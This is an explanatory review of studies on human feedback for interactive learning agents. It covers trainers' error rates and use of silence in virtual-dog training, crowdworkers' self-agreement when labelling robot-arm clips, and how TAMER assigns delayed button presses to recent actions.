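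Bad timing is also hard to count. With a new rat every two seconds, a late reward can fall on the dog's next move. If that move happens to be correct, the late reward looks like a correct label. Most late rewards will therefore go unnoticed when the dog is right 80% of the time, but most will show up as errors when the dog is untrained. Loftin and colleagues do not model delay, though they suggest averaging feedback over a longer window, as some work with the TAMER algorithm does.

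### Two decisions behind each label

Loftin and colleagues assume that after each move, a trainer judges whether it was correct, and she gets this wrong with probability ε. If she thinks the move was correct, she stays silent with probability μ+ and otherwise rewards it. If she thinks it was wrong, she stays silent with probability μ− and otherwise punishes it.

The table gives the chance of each response from a hypothetical trainer with an ε of 0.085 who rewards most of what she approves of (μ+ = 0.1) and rarely punishes (μ− = 0.9).

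| Response | The move was correct | The move was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) = 82% | ε(1 − μ+) = 8% |
| Punishment | ε(1 − μ−) = 1% | (1 − ε)(1 − μ−) = 9% |
| Silence | (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ− = 17% | εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ− = 83% |

This trainer rewards 8% of wrong moves and punishes only 9% of them, so when she responds to a wrong move, she is nearly as likely to reward it as to punish it. She judges more than nine moves in ten correctly, so she isn't careless, but she shows most of her disapproval by doing nothing.

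The researchers used μ+ and μ− to sort sessions into four strategies. In a balanced session, the trainer responds to more than half of the correct moves and more than half of the wrong ones. In a reward-focused session, she responds to most correct moves but stays silent after most wrong ones, and in a punishment-focused session she does the reverse. In an inactive session, she stays silent after most correct moves and most wrong ones.

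They estimated μ+ as the share of correct moves that received no response, and μ− as the same share for wrong moves. These estimates are slightly off, because trainers sometimes stay silent after a correct move that they think is wrong. For the trainer in the table, the estimates would be 0.17 and 0.83 instead of 0.1 and 0.9. The difference would rarely put a session in the wrong category, because the cut-off is one half.

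### Most volunteers rewarded, most paid workers did both

The strategies differed sharply between the two groups.

| Trainers and learner | Balanced | Reward-focused | Punishment-focused | Inactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, dog | 93 (41%) | 125 (55%) | 6 | 3 |
| Mechanical Turk, dog | 151 (85%) | 25 (14%) | 1 | 1 |
| Mechanical Turk, robot | 188 (88%) | 21 (10%) | 0 | 4 |
| Mechanical Turk, snake | 64 (84%) | 7 (9%) | 2 | 3 |
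| Mechanical Turk, arrow | 43 (83%) | 6 (12%) | 1 | 2 |

These are numbers of sessions, and many people trained more than one dog. In the first volunteer study, for example, 51 people finished at least two sessions, according to the technical report by Loftin and colleagues. One of the 2014 papers reports the volunteers' 227 sessions as 227 participants, but only 169 volunteers took part.

Experience with real dogs explains at least some of the difference. Dog trainers often reward good behaviour with treats and otherwise withhold them, because punishment tends to have more unwanted side effects. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were significantly more likely to use a reward-focused strategy. In the second, only four people had no experience, and 75% of sessions began with a reward-focused strategy, compared with 44% in the first. Because the researchers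 deliberately recruited dog trainers, the 55% in the table is a poor guide to how common the strategy is among people in general.

The learner's appearance made no clear difference to people's training strategies, although Loftin and colleagues had expected people to be more reluctant to punish a dog than a snake or an arrow. The mix of strategies didn't differ significantly between the dog and the robot (p > 0.21) or between the snake and the arrow (p = 0.10). Among people with no dog-training experience, a somewhat larger share seemed to avoid punishing the dog than the robot, which the researchers treat as weak evidence of empathy. With only 59 reward-focused sessions across all four learners, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

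Having the dog cry out when punished also did not significantly change participants' strategies. In the two studies with the cry, 24% of sessions were reward-focused, compared with 14% and 10% in the comparison groups. Each study had only 30 participants, so a real effect is still quite plausible.

Most people kept to one strategy. In the first volunteer study, trainers used the same strategy in both halves of 85% of sessions. The most common change, in ten of the 144 sessions, was from a reward-focused strategy to a balanced one. The researchers suggest that these trainers began to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly right, to preserve what it had learned.

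### Silence as a deliberate "wrong"

One volunteer wrote, "I tried to Reward only", and gave the dog no feedback when it ran the wrong way. The volunteer had noticed the mistake and deliberately stayed silent. That was a correct judgement, but an error rate based on explicit labels doesn't count it.

In the model, the dog can learn a lot from such a silence. An untrained dog gives each of its four moves a 25% chance of being correct. It runs left, and the reward-focused trainer from the earlier table does nothing. She stays silent after 83% of wrong moves but only 17% of correct ones, so the probability that left is correct falls to 6%. An explicit punishment would have lowered it only slightly further, to 3%.

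If the trainer were punishment-focused, with μ+ and μ− swapped, the same silence would instead raise the probability for left from 25% to 62%. If she were equally likely to stay silent whatever she thought of the move, the probability would stay at 25%.

A trainer can also change what silence means during a session. One volunteer began by rewarding every correct move and ignoring mistakes. As the dog improved, the volunteer started rewarding only some of the correct moves, so silence no longer clearly meant "wrong". Loftin and colleagues' model can't represent this change because μ+ and μ− stay fixed for the whole session.

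Peng, Loftin and colleagues (2015) found that the task matters too. In *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, they asked 30 Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to carry out commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". This time, about four in five sessions were inactive, and most of the rest were punishment-focused. The dog still learned the right behaviour in 90% of the tasks.

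Peng and colleagues think that people ignored correct steps because the dog often took them without any feedback. A learner that had been trained by reward-focused trainers in the rat task to treat silence as "wrong" would have counted most of its correct steps here as mistakes. Some silence may not have been a judgement. When people trained the same task more than once, they gave less explicit feedback over time in 70% of cases, and the researchers suspect that many were watching to see whether the dog had learned.

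### What a learner gains by interpreting silence

Loftin and colleagues built two algorithms on this model. SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning) uses values of ε, μ+ and μ− that the designer sets in advance. With I-SABL (inferring SABL), the designer must still set ε, but the algorithm infers the trainer's strategy during the session. Cederborg and colleagues told their Pac-Man trainers how the learner would treat silence, whereas I-SABL adapts to whatever the trainer already does.

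I-SABL gives each move a score in each situation:

score = α × (rewards − punishments) + β × silences

The value of α depends on how reliable the labels are, and β depends on the trainer's strategy. For the reward-focused trainer in the earlier table, if the learner knew her strategy, α would be ln(0.915/0.085), or 2.38, and β would be ln(0.168/0.832), or −1.60. Two rewards would add 4.75 to a move's score and three silences would subtract 4.80, so the silences would roughly cancel the rewards. β would be positive for a punishment-focused trainer and zero for a balanced trainer with equal μ+ and μ−.

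In practice, the learner isn't given the strategy, so it has to estimate the strategy and the correct moves together. It starts with a random guess at the correct moves and finds the values of μ+ and μ− that best explain the feedback so far. It uses those values to calculate new scores, chooses the best move in each situation, and repeats the process until its choices stop changing.

In the first volunteer study, the researchers compared SABL with two algorithms that count a reward as +1 and a punishment as −1, then choose the move with the highest average. One ignores silence, as TAMER does, and the other counts it as zero. With SABL, the dog learned the correct move for all 12 situations in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for the other two algorithms.

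The researchers set both μ+ and μ− to 0.1, which makes SABL ignore silence, so this result is not evidence that interpreting silence helps. SABL's advantage must have come from something else, such as its probabilistic treatment of labels, or its use of only the trainer's last press after each move, while its rivals added up all the presses.

The second volunteer study is the better test because it compared SABL with I-SABL. The dog learned all 12 situations in 50% of sessions with I-SABL and 23% with SABL. I-SABL also needed significantly fewer moves to learn all 12 (p = 0.01), but it was no faster at learning the first half or three quarters of them. This makes sense, because the learner needs some explicit labels before it can infer how a trainer uses silence. Most of these volunteers were dog trainers who preferred to reward, so the benefit would probably be smaller with the Mechanical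 Turk workers.

Loftin and colleagues then used simulated trainers to see what happens when a learner assumes the wrong strategy. The learner moved around a 15-by-15 grid and had to work out which of 192 possible policies the trainer wanted. They set ε to 0.05, closer to the measured rates than the higher value their learners had assumed in the user studies. The table gives the average number of steps before the learner identified the right policy.

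| Learner | Balanced trainer | Reward-focused trainer | Punishment-focused trainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-SABL | 44 | 69 | 76 |
| SABL, assuming balanced | 47 | 153 | 191 |
| SABL, assuming reward-focused | 67 | 65 | failed in most runs |
| SABL, assuming punishment-focused | 66 | failed in most runs | 51 |

With a reward-focused trainer, a learner that ignored silence took more than twice as long as one that interpreted it correctly. A learner that interpreted it backwards usually failed, because it treated silence after a wrong move as approval. I-SABL did nearly as well as a learner that knew the trainer's strategy, though it was somewhat slower with punishment-focused trainers. The simulated trainers followed the model exactly and never changed their strategy, so these gains are probably larger than a designer should expect with people.

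### One trainer, three error rates

A reward-focused trainer can seem to become more accurate just because the learner improves. To show how large this effect is at the volunteers' error rate, suppose the same trainer as before (ε = 0.085, μ+ = 0.1, μ− = 0.9) watches 10,000 moves by each of three dogs.

| Moves that are correct | Explicit labels | Wrong labels | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
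| 20% | 3,008 | 629 | 21% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 425 | 8.5% |
| 80% | 6,992 | 221 | 3.2% |

The worst dog makes 8,000 wrong moves and 2,000 correct ones. She mistakes 680 of the wrong moves for correct ones and rewards 612 of them. She also mistakes 170 of the correct moves for wrong ones but punishes only 17 of them, so she gives 629 wrong labels. She stays silent after most of the wrong moves that she judges correctly, so those judgements produce no labels. With the best dog, she has many more correct moves to reward, so wrong labels are a small share of all her labels.

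A balanced trainer with the same ε, and with both μ+ and μ− at 0.1, would give each dog 9,000 labels, 765 of them wrong, so her error rate would be 8.5% for every dog.

Researchers can remove this distortion by counting rewards for correct and wrong moves separately. With the worst dog, the reward-focused trainer rewards 7.65% of wrong moves and 82.35% of correct ones. Under the model, the ratio of these rates equals ε / (1 − ε), so ε is 0.085 whichever dog she trains. The same calculation works with punishments.

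Loftin and colleagues say they used only actions with explicit feedback, but they don't explain how they calculated their averages. Their figures depend on how well the dogs performed if they divided wrong labels by all labels, but shouldn't if they fitted the full model.

### Can the two rates be compared?

If the researchers used simple division, the 3.4% from the Mechanical Turk study is easier to interpret. In that study, 87% of the reported sessions were balanced, so the share of wrong labels should be close to ε however well the dog learned. The volunteers' 8.5% is less certain because more than half of their sessions were reward-focused. Their dogs may also have performed worse, since some used the two rival algorithms, which rarely learned the whole task, while every dog on Mechanical Turk used SABL or I-SABL.

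A rough calculation suggests that strategy can't explain the whole gap. The calculation assumes that the volunteers had the same ε as the paid workers, 0.034, and that 55% of them were reward-focused, with the same μ+ and μ− as the trainer above. Their measured rate would then be 3.4% if their dogs were right half the time, and only about 5.7% even if their dogs had never done better than random guessing.

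The volunteers may have made more mistakes, perhaps because they had no cash bonus to earn. The difference could also come from the exclusions. A trainer who confuses the two buttons for a whole session gives almost nothing but wrong labels, and her dog learns the wrong moves. On Mechanical Turk, the 50% rule would remove her session. A volunteer's session would count as long as she pressed the button to end it. If the buttons were confused in one volunteer session in 20 and the rest had an error rate of 3.4%, the average would be about 8.1%, close to the published figure. Nobody can check this, because Loftin and colleagues published only averages. A median, or the rate for each trainer, would have shown whether a few people made most of the mistakes.

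The papers also don't say whether the 3.4% is the average of the trainers' error rates or the share of all labels that were wrong. If one trainer gives 20 labels and another gives 180, and each gets six wrong, their error rates average 17%, but only 6% of all their labels are wrong. It is also unclear how many people the 3.4% covers. The journal paper lists 162 participants in that study and 444 in the first three Mechanical Turk studies together, whereas *Learning Something from Nothing* gives 211 for the same three.

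Corrected presses raise a similar problem, because SABL and I-SABL used only the last press after each move. If the researchers counted errors the same way, ε leaves out every slip that people corrected in time and so understates the rate of wrong presses. If they counted every press, a trainer who gave "up to 5 rewards per successful guess", as one volunteer did, could add five correct labels for a single judgement.

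So the published figures don't show that paid workers judge a dog's moves better than volunteers do. They are more useful as a rough estimate that, on an easy task, people who finish their sessions get 3% to 9% of their explicit labels wrong. If trainers focus on rewards, the error rate may be considerably higher early on, when the learner is still making most of its mistakes.

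## Judging a robot arm twice: how often people contradict themselves

Loftin and colleagues could count wrong labels because the virtual dog always had one obviously correct move. In many robot tasks, several moves may help, so Yu and colleagues instead asked people to judge the same movements twice. Workers who used good and bad buttons changed their label on 23.7% of the clips.

If each movement has one correct label, at least 11.9% of those workers' labels were wrong. The true rate was probably higher, but self-agreement is of very little use for estimating how much higher.

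### The same 100 clips, twice

The robot, a humanoid with a jointed arm, had to reach and press a green button. At each step, the gripper moved 4 to 5 centimetres left, right, forward, backward or down. Yu and colleagues filmed a half-trained version of the robot making six attempts, three of which succeeded. They cut the film into 100 three-second clips, each showing one move.

The researchers recruited 90 workers on Mechanical Turk. Half of them rated each clip "good" or "bad", and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. Before starting, everyone watched an example video of a person pressing the button. The researchers didn't show the robot in this video because it might have biased the workers' feedback.

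After the 100th clip, the website showed the same 100 again. In a pilot test, three robotics experts did not notice the repetition. Choosing a number was barely slower than choosing between two buttons, and the study took about half an hour either way.

Researchers had mostly avoided scores because they expected them to be noisier. The repeated clips were a way to check this.

### How often the answers matched

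The last column of the table shows how often a worker's two answers would match if the worker picked both at random, with every answer equally likely.

| Feedback | What counts as a match | Self-agreement | Random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Same label | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Same score | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

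Yu and colleagues conclude that scores are about as consistent as good-or-bad labels if small mismatches are allowed (p = 0.775 for differences of up to two points). But a two-point allowance is generous, because a 7 then matches anything from 5 to 9, nearly half the scale.

The random rates in the table are also too low for anyone who favours certain answers. A worker who gives only 6s, 7s and 8s will always match herself within two points, even if she picks among them at random. Likewise, someone who presses the "good" button on a random 90% of clips will agree with herself 82% of the time, which is better than the workers' average.

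A fairer comparison would convert each worker's scores to "good" or "bad" using that worker's own cutoff, then count how many clips switched labels. The published figures do show that people rarely give a clip exactly the same score twice, so the difference between a 6 and a 7 should carry little weight in training.

### From contradictions to wrong labels

If a worker gives the same clip two contradictory labels, one of them is wrong by any fixed standard. The average worker did this on 23.7 of the 100 clips, so at least 23.7 of her 200 labels (11.9%) were wrong.

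This minimum assumes that she was right whenever she gave the same label twice. But a worker who makes random mistakes will sometimes make the same one twice. Suppose she misjudges every clip with the same probability ε, independently at each viewing. Her labels match if both are right or both are wrong:

P(match) = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε)

Setting this to 0.763 gives ε(1 − ε) = 0.1185, so ε is about 13.7%. The worker would be wrong both times on about two clips in 100, which is why this estimate is slightly above the minimum. The equation also has a solution at 86.3%, because a worker who was wrong that often would agree with herself as often as one who was wrong 13.7% of the time.

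The estimate of 13.7% depends on how the mistakes are spread across workers and clips. Each row of the next table describes an invented group of 45 workers who would agree with themselves about as often as Yu and colleagues measured.

| The 45 workers | Self-agreement | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Never make the same mistake twice | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Each misjudge 13.7% of clips, at random | 76.3% | 13.7% |
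| 24 make no mistakes and 21 press buttons at random | 76.7% | 23.3% |
| Hold a firm wrong opinion about 10 clips, and press against their own opinion 13.7% of the time | 76.3% | 21.0% |

The group with 21 random workers has a much higher error rate because a worker who presses at random gets half of her labels wrong but still matches herself half the time. An average over all 45 workers can't show whether the group is split this way. The error rate will also be higher than 13.7% if workers find some clips easy and guess on the rest.

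People who firmly hold a wrong opinion will give the same wrong answer every time they see the clips, so self-agreement can't reveal their mistakes. In principle, both answers could be wrong in every matching pair, which would make the error rate about 88%. Self-agreement alone therefore shows only that the error rate is between 12% and 88%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about repeated mistakes or a reference policy.

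Even the minimum is higher than the 3.4% and 8.5% that Loftin and colleagues reported for the virtual dog. But their trainers could stay silent when unsure, while Yu and colleagues' workers had to label each clip before seeing the next. Having to guess on hard clips is likely to raise the error rate.

### When the standard changes between viewings

The minimum of 11.9% also holds only if each worker applied the same standard throughout, and many didn't. Yu and colleagues found that, of the 45 workers with buttons, 23 gave over five more "good" labels per 100 in the second session, 10 gave over five fewer, and 12 changed by five or less. Of the 45 who gave scores, 25 raised their average by more than half a point, 16 lowered it by more than half a point, and only 4 changed by less than that.

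Some of these changes would happen by chance. If the workers who used buttons had kept a fixed standard and made random mistakes on 13.7% of clips, about 12 of the 45 would still have changed by more than five labels. If all 45 had pressed buttons at random, about 20 would have changed that much. The actual number was 33, so many workers had probably changed how they judged the robot.

A stricter statistical test, corrected for the number of workers, found a significant change in 15 of the 45 workers who used buttons and 27 of the 45 who gave scores. The higher count doesn't prove that people who give scores change their standards more often, because a score has 11 possible values instead of two, which lets the test detect smaller changes. The test compares only the overall mix of answers in each session, so it would miss a worker who switched 20 clips from good to bad and another 20 from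 bad to good.

By a rough calculation, a worker who first marked about half the clips "good" would have to change that total by about 20 clips to pass this test. She could then agree with herself on at most 80% of the clips, however carefully she applied her standard in each session. If all 15 workers changed their totals by that much, the changes would account for about 7 of the 23.7 contradictions per 100 clips. Without those contradictions, the minimum error rate would fall from 11.9% to between 8% and 9%.

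A worker who changes her standard is not necessarily careless. At the start, she has only seen a person press the button, presumably without difficulty, so she may mark a small sideways move "bad" because it seems slow. After watching the robot fail three times, she may see the same move as decent progress and mark it "good". Georgiou and colleagues found that different people score the same failure by different sensible rules, and one person can switch rules halfway through a session. But a bored worker might also start pressing "good" out of habit, which would produce the same labels. An interview could help tell these workers apart.

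Both are a problem for the learner. If it adds up labels, as policy shaping does, an early "bad" and a later "good" cancel out, even if the trainer had a good reason to change her mind.

### Scores compared with a trained model

Workers who gave scores also seemed to disagree more with each other. On average, a worker's scores differed significantly from those of 84.4% of the other workers, compared with 58.1% for workers who used buttons. Much of this could come from how people use the scale. If Ana gives every clip two points more than Ben does, their scores may well differ significantly even though they agree about which moves are better.

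Yu and colleagues also checked the feedback against three quantities that learning algorithms estimate, all based on Q-values. An action's Q-value is the expected total reward if the robot takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards.

Suppose the Q-values for the five moves are 9 for left, 8 for forward, 6 for backward, 5 for right and 4 for down. For TAMER, an algorithm that learns to predict the trainer's feedback, the researchers divided each Q-value by the sum of all five, so moving forward gets 8/32, or 0.25. For policy shaping, they ranked the moves, which puts forward second. For the COACH algorithm, they used the advantage, which is the move's Q-value minus the state's value. If the robot would otherwise make the best move, the state's value is 9 and moving forward has an advantage of −1.

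A trainer's "good" label for the forward move therefore fits the move's high Q-value but conflicts with its negative advantage. The label counts as a mistake if the algorithm treats it as a measure of advantage rather than Q-value.

The researchers had expected scores to track these quantities less well than good-or-bad labels do, but they found no significant difference for Q-values (p = 0.97), ranks (p = 0.75) or advantages (p = 0.81). With 45 workers in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference. The tests also only compare the two kinds of feedback with each other, so both could have tracked the model poorly.

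A correlation also doesn't measure how often people are wrong. A worker who scores every move two points too low can still have a perfect correlation with the model if she ranks the moves correctly.

### How STEADY rescales the scores

Whether a score of 7 is praise or criticism depends on how harshly the trainer scores. Suppose a worker gives 9 to moves she likes and 7 to moves she doesn't. A learner that counts anything above 5 as "good" will treat both scores as approval.

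Yu and colleagues designed an algorithm called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics) to find where each trainer divides positive from negative scores. It starts with the trainer's first 20 scores, putting those above their average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group. It then adds each later score to whichever group leaves the two further apart, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This distance is the average amount scores would have to shift to turn one group's distribution into the other's.

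When a new score is within three standard deviations of both groups' averages, STEADY moves the positive group's lowest score into the negative group and the negative group's highest score into the positive group. This is meant to reduce the overlap between the groups.

STEADY also gives each score a weight, which should be larger for scores far out on their own group's side than for scores between the two groups. The learner receives this weight as a positive or negative reward, depending on the score's group.

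Suppose the positive scores form a bell curve around 8, with a standard deviation of 1, and the negative scores centre on 2. A 9 gets a weight of 1.84 and a 7 gets 0.84. But the formula gives a 6 a weight of 0.98, more than a 7, even though the 6 is closer to the negative group. This seems to contradict the purpose of the weights, so the printed formula may contain an error.

The researchers tested STEADY by using TAMER to train the robot on the workers' feedback, with no other reward. They trained a separate model for each worker, ran each model ten times on the real robot, and scored it with the task's own reward, which could range from −50 to 14. The table shows how far the other methods fell short of STEADY.

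| Feedback used for training | Average reward below STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad labels | 4.22 |
| Scores, with anything above 5 counted as good | 4.99 |
| Scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scores, with anything above the recent average counted as good | 6.07 |

All four differences were statistically significant. Pressing the button earns 10 points, so a gain of 4.22 is roughly equivalent to succeeding in four more runs out of ten, if nothing else changed. The other three ways of using scores all did slightly worse on average than good-or-bad labels, so asking people for more detail didn't help the robot on its own.

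The experiment doesn't show which part of STEADY helped, because STEADY changes both the sign and the weight of a score, and the researchers didn't test the new signs without the new weights. They also didn't adjust the good-or-bad labels, although the workers who gave them had personal standards too. Adjusting for how readily each worker pressed "good" might have narrowed the gap.

STEADY could also work poorly for a robot that performs well, because it always creates a negative group. If a trainer's first 20 scores are all 9s and 10s, STEADY will treat the 9s as criticism. This was less of a problem here because half the robot's attempts failed, but a learner that improves during a live session may receive mostly high scores.

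### Short clips and unscreened workers

Yu and colleagues wanted to measure what ordinary crowdworkers can do, so they required only at least 50 approved tasks and a 95% approval rate, mainly to keep out automated clicking. Workers who met these requirements could still have failed to pay attention to all 200 clips. A few inattentive workers would lower the average self-agreement, so the figure for a careful trainer could be considerably higher than 76.3%.

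The clips may also have made the judgement harder. A movement of 4 or 5 centimetres can be difficult to see on video, especially if it is towards or away from the camera. Someone standing beside the robot might judge the same move more easily.

The workers had an easier job than live trainers because the website didn't move on until they answered. The robot also didn't learn from their feedback, so they had no progress to react to. The self-agreement figures therefore mostly measure how consistently people judge recorded movements.

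Workers saw each clip and its repeat within the same half-hour. Yu and colleagues say they repeated each clip only once so that people wouldn't notice, and that they therefore can't tell how feedback changes over longer periods.

### Other studies with repeated labels

Other researchers have also had people label the same robot behaviour more than once, though usually to check the quality of a dataset. In *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation* (2021), Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues measured how consistently four people scored simulated robots moving through rooms with people in them. Each person scored 200 clips twice, on a scale from 0 to 100.

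The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The four people's agreement with themselves ranged from 0.81 to 0.88 when they judged only whether the robot disturbed anyone, and from 0.71 to 0.76 when they also had to consider whether it was moving efficiently towards its goal. A trainer who has to combine two criteria in one score may weigh them differently each time.

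Yu and colleagues' 76.3% for buttons corresponds to a kappa of at most about 0.53. But Bachiller and colleagues let people replay the clips as often as they liked and told them what the scores meant (20 was "undesirable" and 80 was "very good"). Either the replays or the explanations could have made people's scores more consistent, and four people are too few for a general estimate.

The interface may also affect how often people contradict themselves. In *FARPLS* (2024), 42 people watched pairs of videos in which a simulated robot arm moved a can and chose the one they preferred. Each person judged 105 different pairs and saw 10 of them again, scattered through the session. With a plain interface, people repeated their choice 79% of the time. Another group used an interface that highlighted details such as collisions, showed varied examples early on and suggested a break after an inconsistent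 answer. They repeated their choice 89% of the time (p = 0.0046) but spent 39% longer labelling.

If each pair had one correct answer, at least 10.5% of the first group's answers to the repeated pairs were wrong, compared with 5.5% for the second group. The second group may have been more consistent without being more accurate, because an interface that points out the same collision twice gives people a reason to repeat their answer, whether or not the collision should determine it. The study also can't show which of the changes helped. The two groups reported similar confidence in their labels, so a trainer's confidence may be a poor guide to her consistency.

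Self-agreement can also help researchers decide whose labels to keep. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, asked people to rate videos of moving robots and repeated five of the questions. The researchers removed 8 of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, because their agreement with themselves was close to chance. Five repeats are very few, as the researchers acknowledge, so a couple of uncertain answers could make a careful person look unreliable. The researchers removed another 6 people whose ratings differed too much from the group's average. Removing people for this reason may exclude careless raters, but it also excludes anyone who consistently applies an unusual standard.

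Zhang, Che and colleagues (2026), in *RobotEQ 3.0*, kept every participant but gave less weight to those who contradicted themselves. Ten people chose which of five actions they would want a robot to take in each of 1,800 scenes, and could choose several. All the options were socially acceptable, so there was no single correct answer to check their choices against. The researchers repeated 20 scenes without telling the participants and calculated how often each person's decision about an action stayed the same.

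They used that share as each person's weight when averaging results across people. People chose 2.24 of the five actions on average, and someone who picked that many at random would repeat their own decision about half the time. Their weight would be about 0.5, so their random choices would still count about half as much as the choices of someone who never contradicted themselves.

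## TAMER: right judgements credited to the wrong action

Yu and colleagues had workers label one clip at a time, but a robot learning in a live session keeps moving while its trainer decides what feedback to give. By the time she presses the button, it may be doing something else.

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), an algorithm that allows for this delay and learns from a person's feedback alone. In three studies from 2009 to 2013, Knox and co-authors tested it on two simulated tasks and a physical robot. They measured how well the learners performed and how often people pressed the buttons, but they didn't count wrong presses. Their best evidence about wrong feedback comes from robot training sessions that failed.

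### Predicting the trainer's feedback

A TAMER learner keeps a model, written Ĥ(s, a), of the score its trainer would give to action a in state s. It repeats three steps:

1. It checks whether the trainer has pressed a button since the last step.
2. If she has, it compares her score with the one it predicted and moves its prediction part of the way towards hers. If she hasn't, it leaves the model alone, because she may have looked away or stopped training.
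3. It predicts her score for every action available in the new state and takes the action with the highest prediction.

Suppose the learner predicts feedback of 0.5 for moving left and 0.2 for moving right. It moves left, and the trainer presses "bad", which counts as −1, so the prediction was 1.5 too high. If the learner corrects 30% of each error, its prediction for left falls to 0.05, and it will move right the next time it is in that state. Knox and Stone found that the learner usually explored enough this way, because a trainer can punish an action until the learner tries another.

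Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, TAMER doesn't add up future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that a person giving feedback has already considered where an action will lead, so her feedback is a complete judgement of that action.

The algorithm has no setting like policy shaping's C for the trainer's reliability, so a slip can do a lot of damage. If the trainer in the example had pressed "good" as she meant to, the prediction for left would have risen from 0.5 to 0.65. Her slip lowered it by three times as much, because each correction is larger when the press differs more from the prediction.

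### How often a late press hits the wrong action

Suppose a trainer takes between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds to react, with every delay in that range equally likely, and the moment she is reacting to is equally likely to fall anywhere within an action. A naive learner credits each press to the action under way when it arrives.

If actions last two seconds, the learner credits a press to the wrong action when the press comes d seconds after the judged moment and that moment falls in the last d seconds of the action, which has a probability of d/2. The average delay is 0.5 seconds, so the learner miscredits 25% of presses. If actions last half a second, the learner miscredits all of the presses that take longer than that, which are half of the total. The other half take 0.35 seconds on average, and the learner miscredits 70% of them. This brings the total to 85% of all presses.

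These figures depend on which moment the trainer judges. If she always reacts to the start of an action, the naive learner miscredits none of her presses when actions last two seconds, but half of them when actions last half a second. If she waits until an action ends to see whether it worked, every press is late. In the virtual-dog task, trainers could probably tell from the dog's first steps whether it was going the right way, which may help explain why Loftin and colleagues measured fairly low error rates with a new rat every two seconds.

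A miscredited press produces a wrong label only if the two actions deserve different labels. Suppose the trainer labels every action and never misjudges one, and whether an action is correct doesn't depend on the one before it. If half of the learner's actions are correct, half of the miscredited presses will be wrong, which gives an error rate of 12.5% for two-second actions and 42.5% for half-second actions. The second rate is close to the 50% expected from random pressing, even though the trainer's judgement is perfect. If 90% of the actions are correct, the rates fall to 4.5% and 15.3%.

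### Dividing a press among recent actions

Knox and Stone's solution was to give each recent action a share of the press. The designer chooses a probability distribution, f, for the trainer's delay. If an action began t₁ seconds before the press and ended t₂ seconds before it, its share is the probability that the delay was between t₂ and t₁:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from t₂ to t₁

For example, suppose actions last half a second, and a press arrives a quarter of a second into the current one. If f is uniform from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, the current action gets 8% of the credit, the previous action gets 83%, and the one before that gets 8%. In the 2009 version, the learner blends the descriptions of these actions in those proportions and predicts one score for the blend. It then corrects its model by the difference between that score and the trainer's.

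The next table compares this method with the naive learner, assuming that the trainer's delays really do follow the chosen distribution.

| Length of each action | Presses the naive learner miscredits | Average share of a press that TAMER gives to wrong actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 20% | 8% |
| 2 seconds | 25% | 10% |
| 1.5 seconds | 33% | 13% |
| 1 second | 50% | 20% |
| 0.5 seconds | 85% | 40% |

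When actions are short, much of the credit still goes to the wrong actions. This matters less if the neighbouring actions vary, because the judged action gets some credit every time the trainer judges it, while the errors fall on different neighbours and partly cancel out. But if a robot always stops after approaching an object, a trainer who likes the approach will also keep rewarding the stop.

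Designers have to guess the distribution, and their guesses vary a lot. Knox and Stone gave no credit to actions less than 0.2 seconds old, since published reaction times suggest people can't respond faster. Their example was a gamma distribution, which rises quickly and then tails off, but they used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds in their experiment with fast actions. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to play the Atari game Bowling from screen images and used a uniform distribution from 0.2 to 4 seconds. A window that wide allows for slow trainers, but if actions lasted half a second, no single action could get more than 13% of the weight.

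*GUIDE* (2024) describes a system that assumes one constant delay. Its trainers give a continuous score by hovering a mouse over a window, so the learner can match each score to what it was doing a fixed time earlier. A fixed correction works well only if it suits the individual trainer. In the illustration above, a correction of half a second would reduce the naive learner's misses from 25% to 7.5% for two-second actions, and from 85% to 30% for half-second actions. But if the trainer were half a second slower, the same correction would leave the misses at 25% and 85%.

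All these methods also assume that feedback refers to past actions, though some trainers use it to hint at what the learner should do next.

### Good scores don't show how many presses were wrong

Knox and Stone tested TAMER with nine people who trained a learner to play Tetris and 19 who trained a simulated car to get out of a valley. They judged the learners by their task scores because they considered it "impractical to impossible" to compare the learners' behavior with what each trainer wanted.

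In Tetris, an action was the placement of a whole piece. Pieces arrived less than once a second, so people had time to judge each one, and the learner didn't need to spread the credit across several actions. By their third game, the learners cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The closest earlier result Knox and Stone could find for the third game was about 42 lines. It came from a version of an algorithm that its designers rejected because it had lost its skill by the fifth game. Some other methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games.

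The car is a harder test of credit assignment because it chose a new action about every 0.15 seconds, faster than anyone can react. Even if people's delays had exactly matched the assumed range of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, about two thirds of the credit from each press would have gone to actions they weren't judging. The car still learned, and on average it earned more reward over 20 attempts than two versions of a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could probably do this because it has to push in one direction for many steps in a row, so neighbouring actions often deserve the same label.

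The five best trainers' cars consistently did better than both versions of the standard algorithm, while the five worst trainers' cars did somewhat worse than one of them. The worst trainers may have misjudged the car's moves, pressed too late for the assumed range or pressed too rarely, but we can't tell which from the scores. Knox and Stone also excluded the first practice run in this task and the first two in Tetris, when trainers were most likely to slip.

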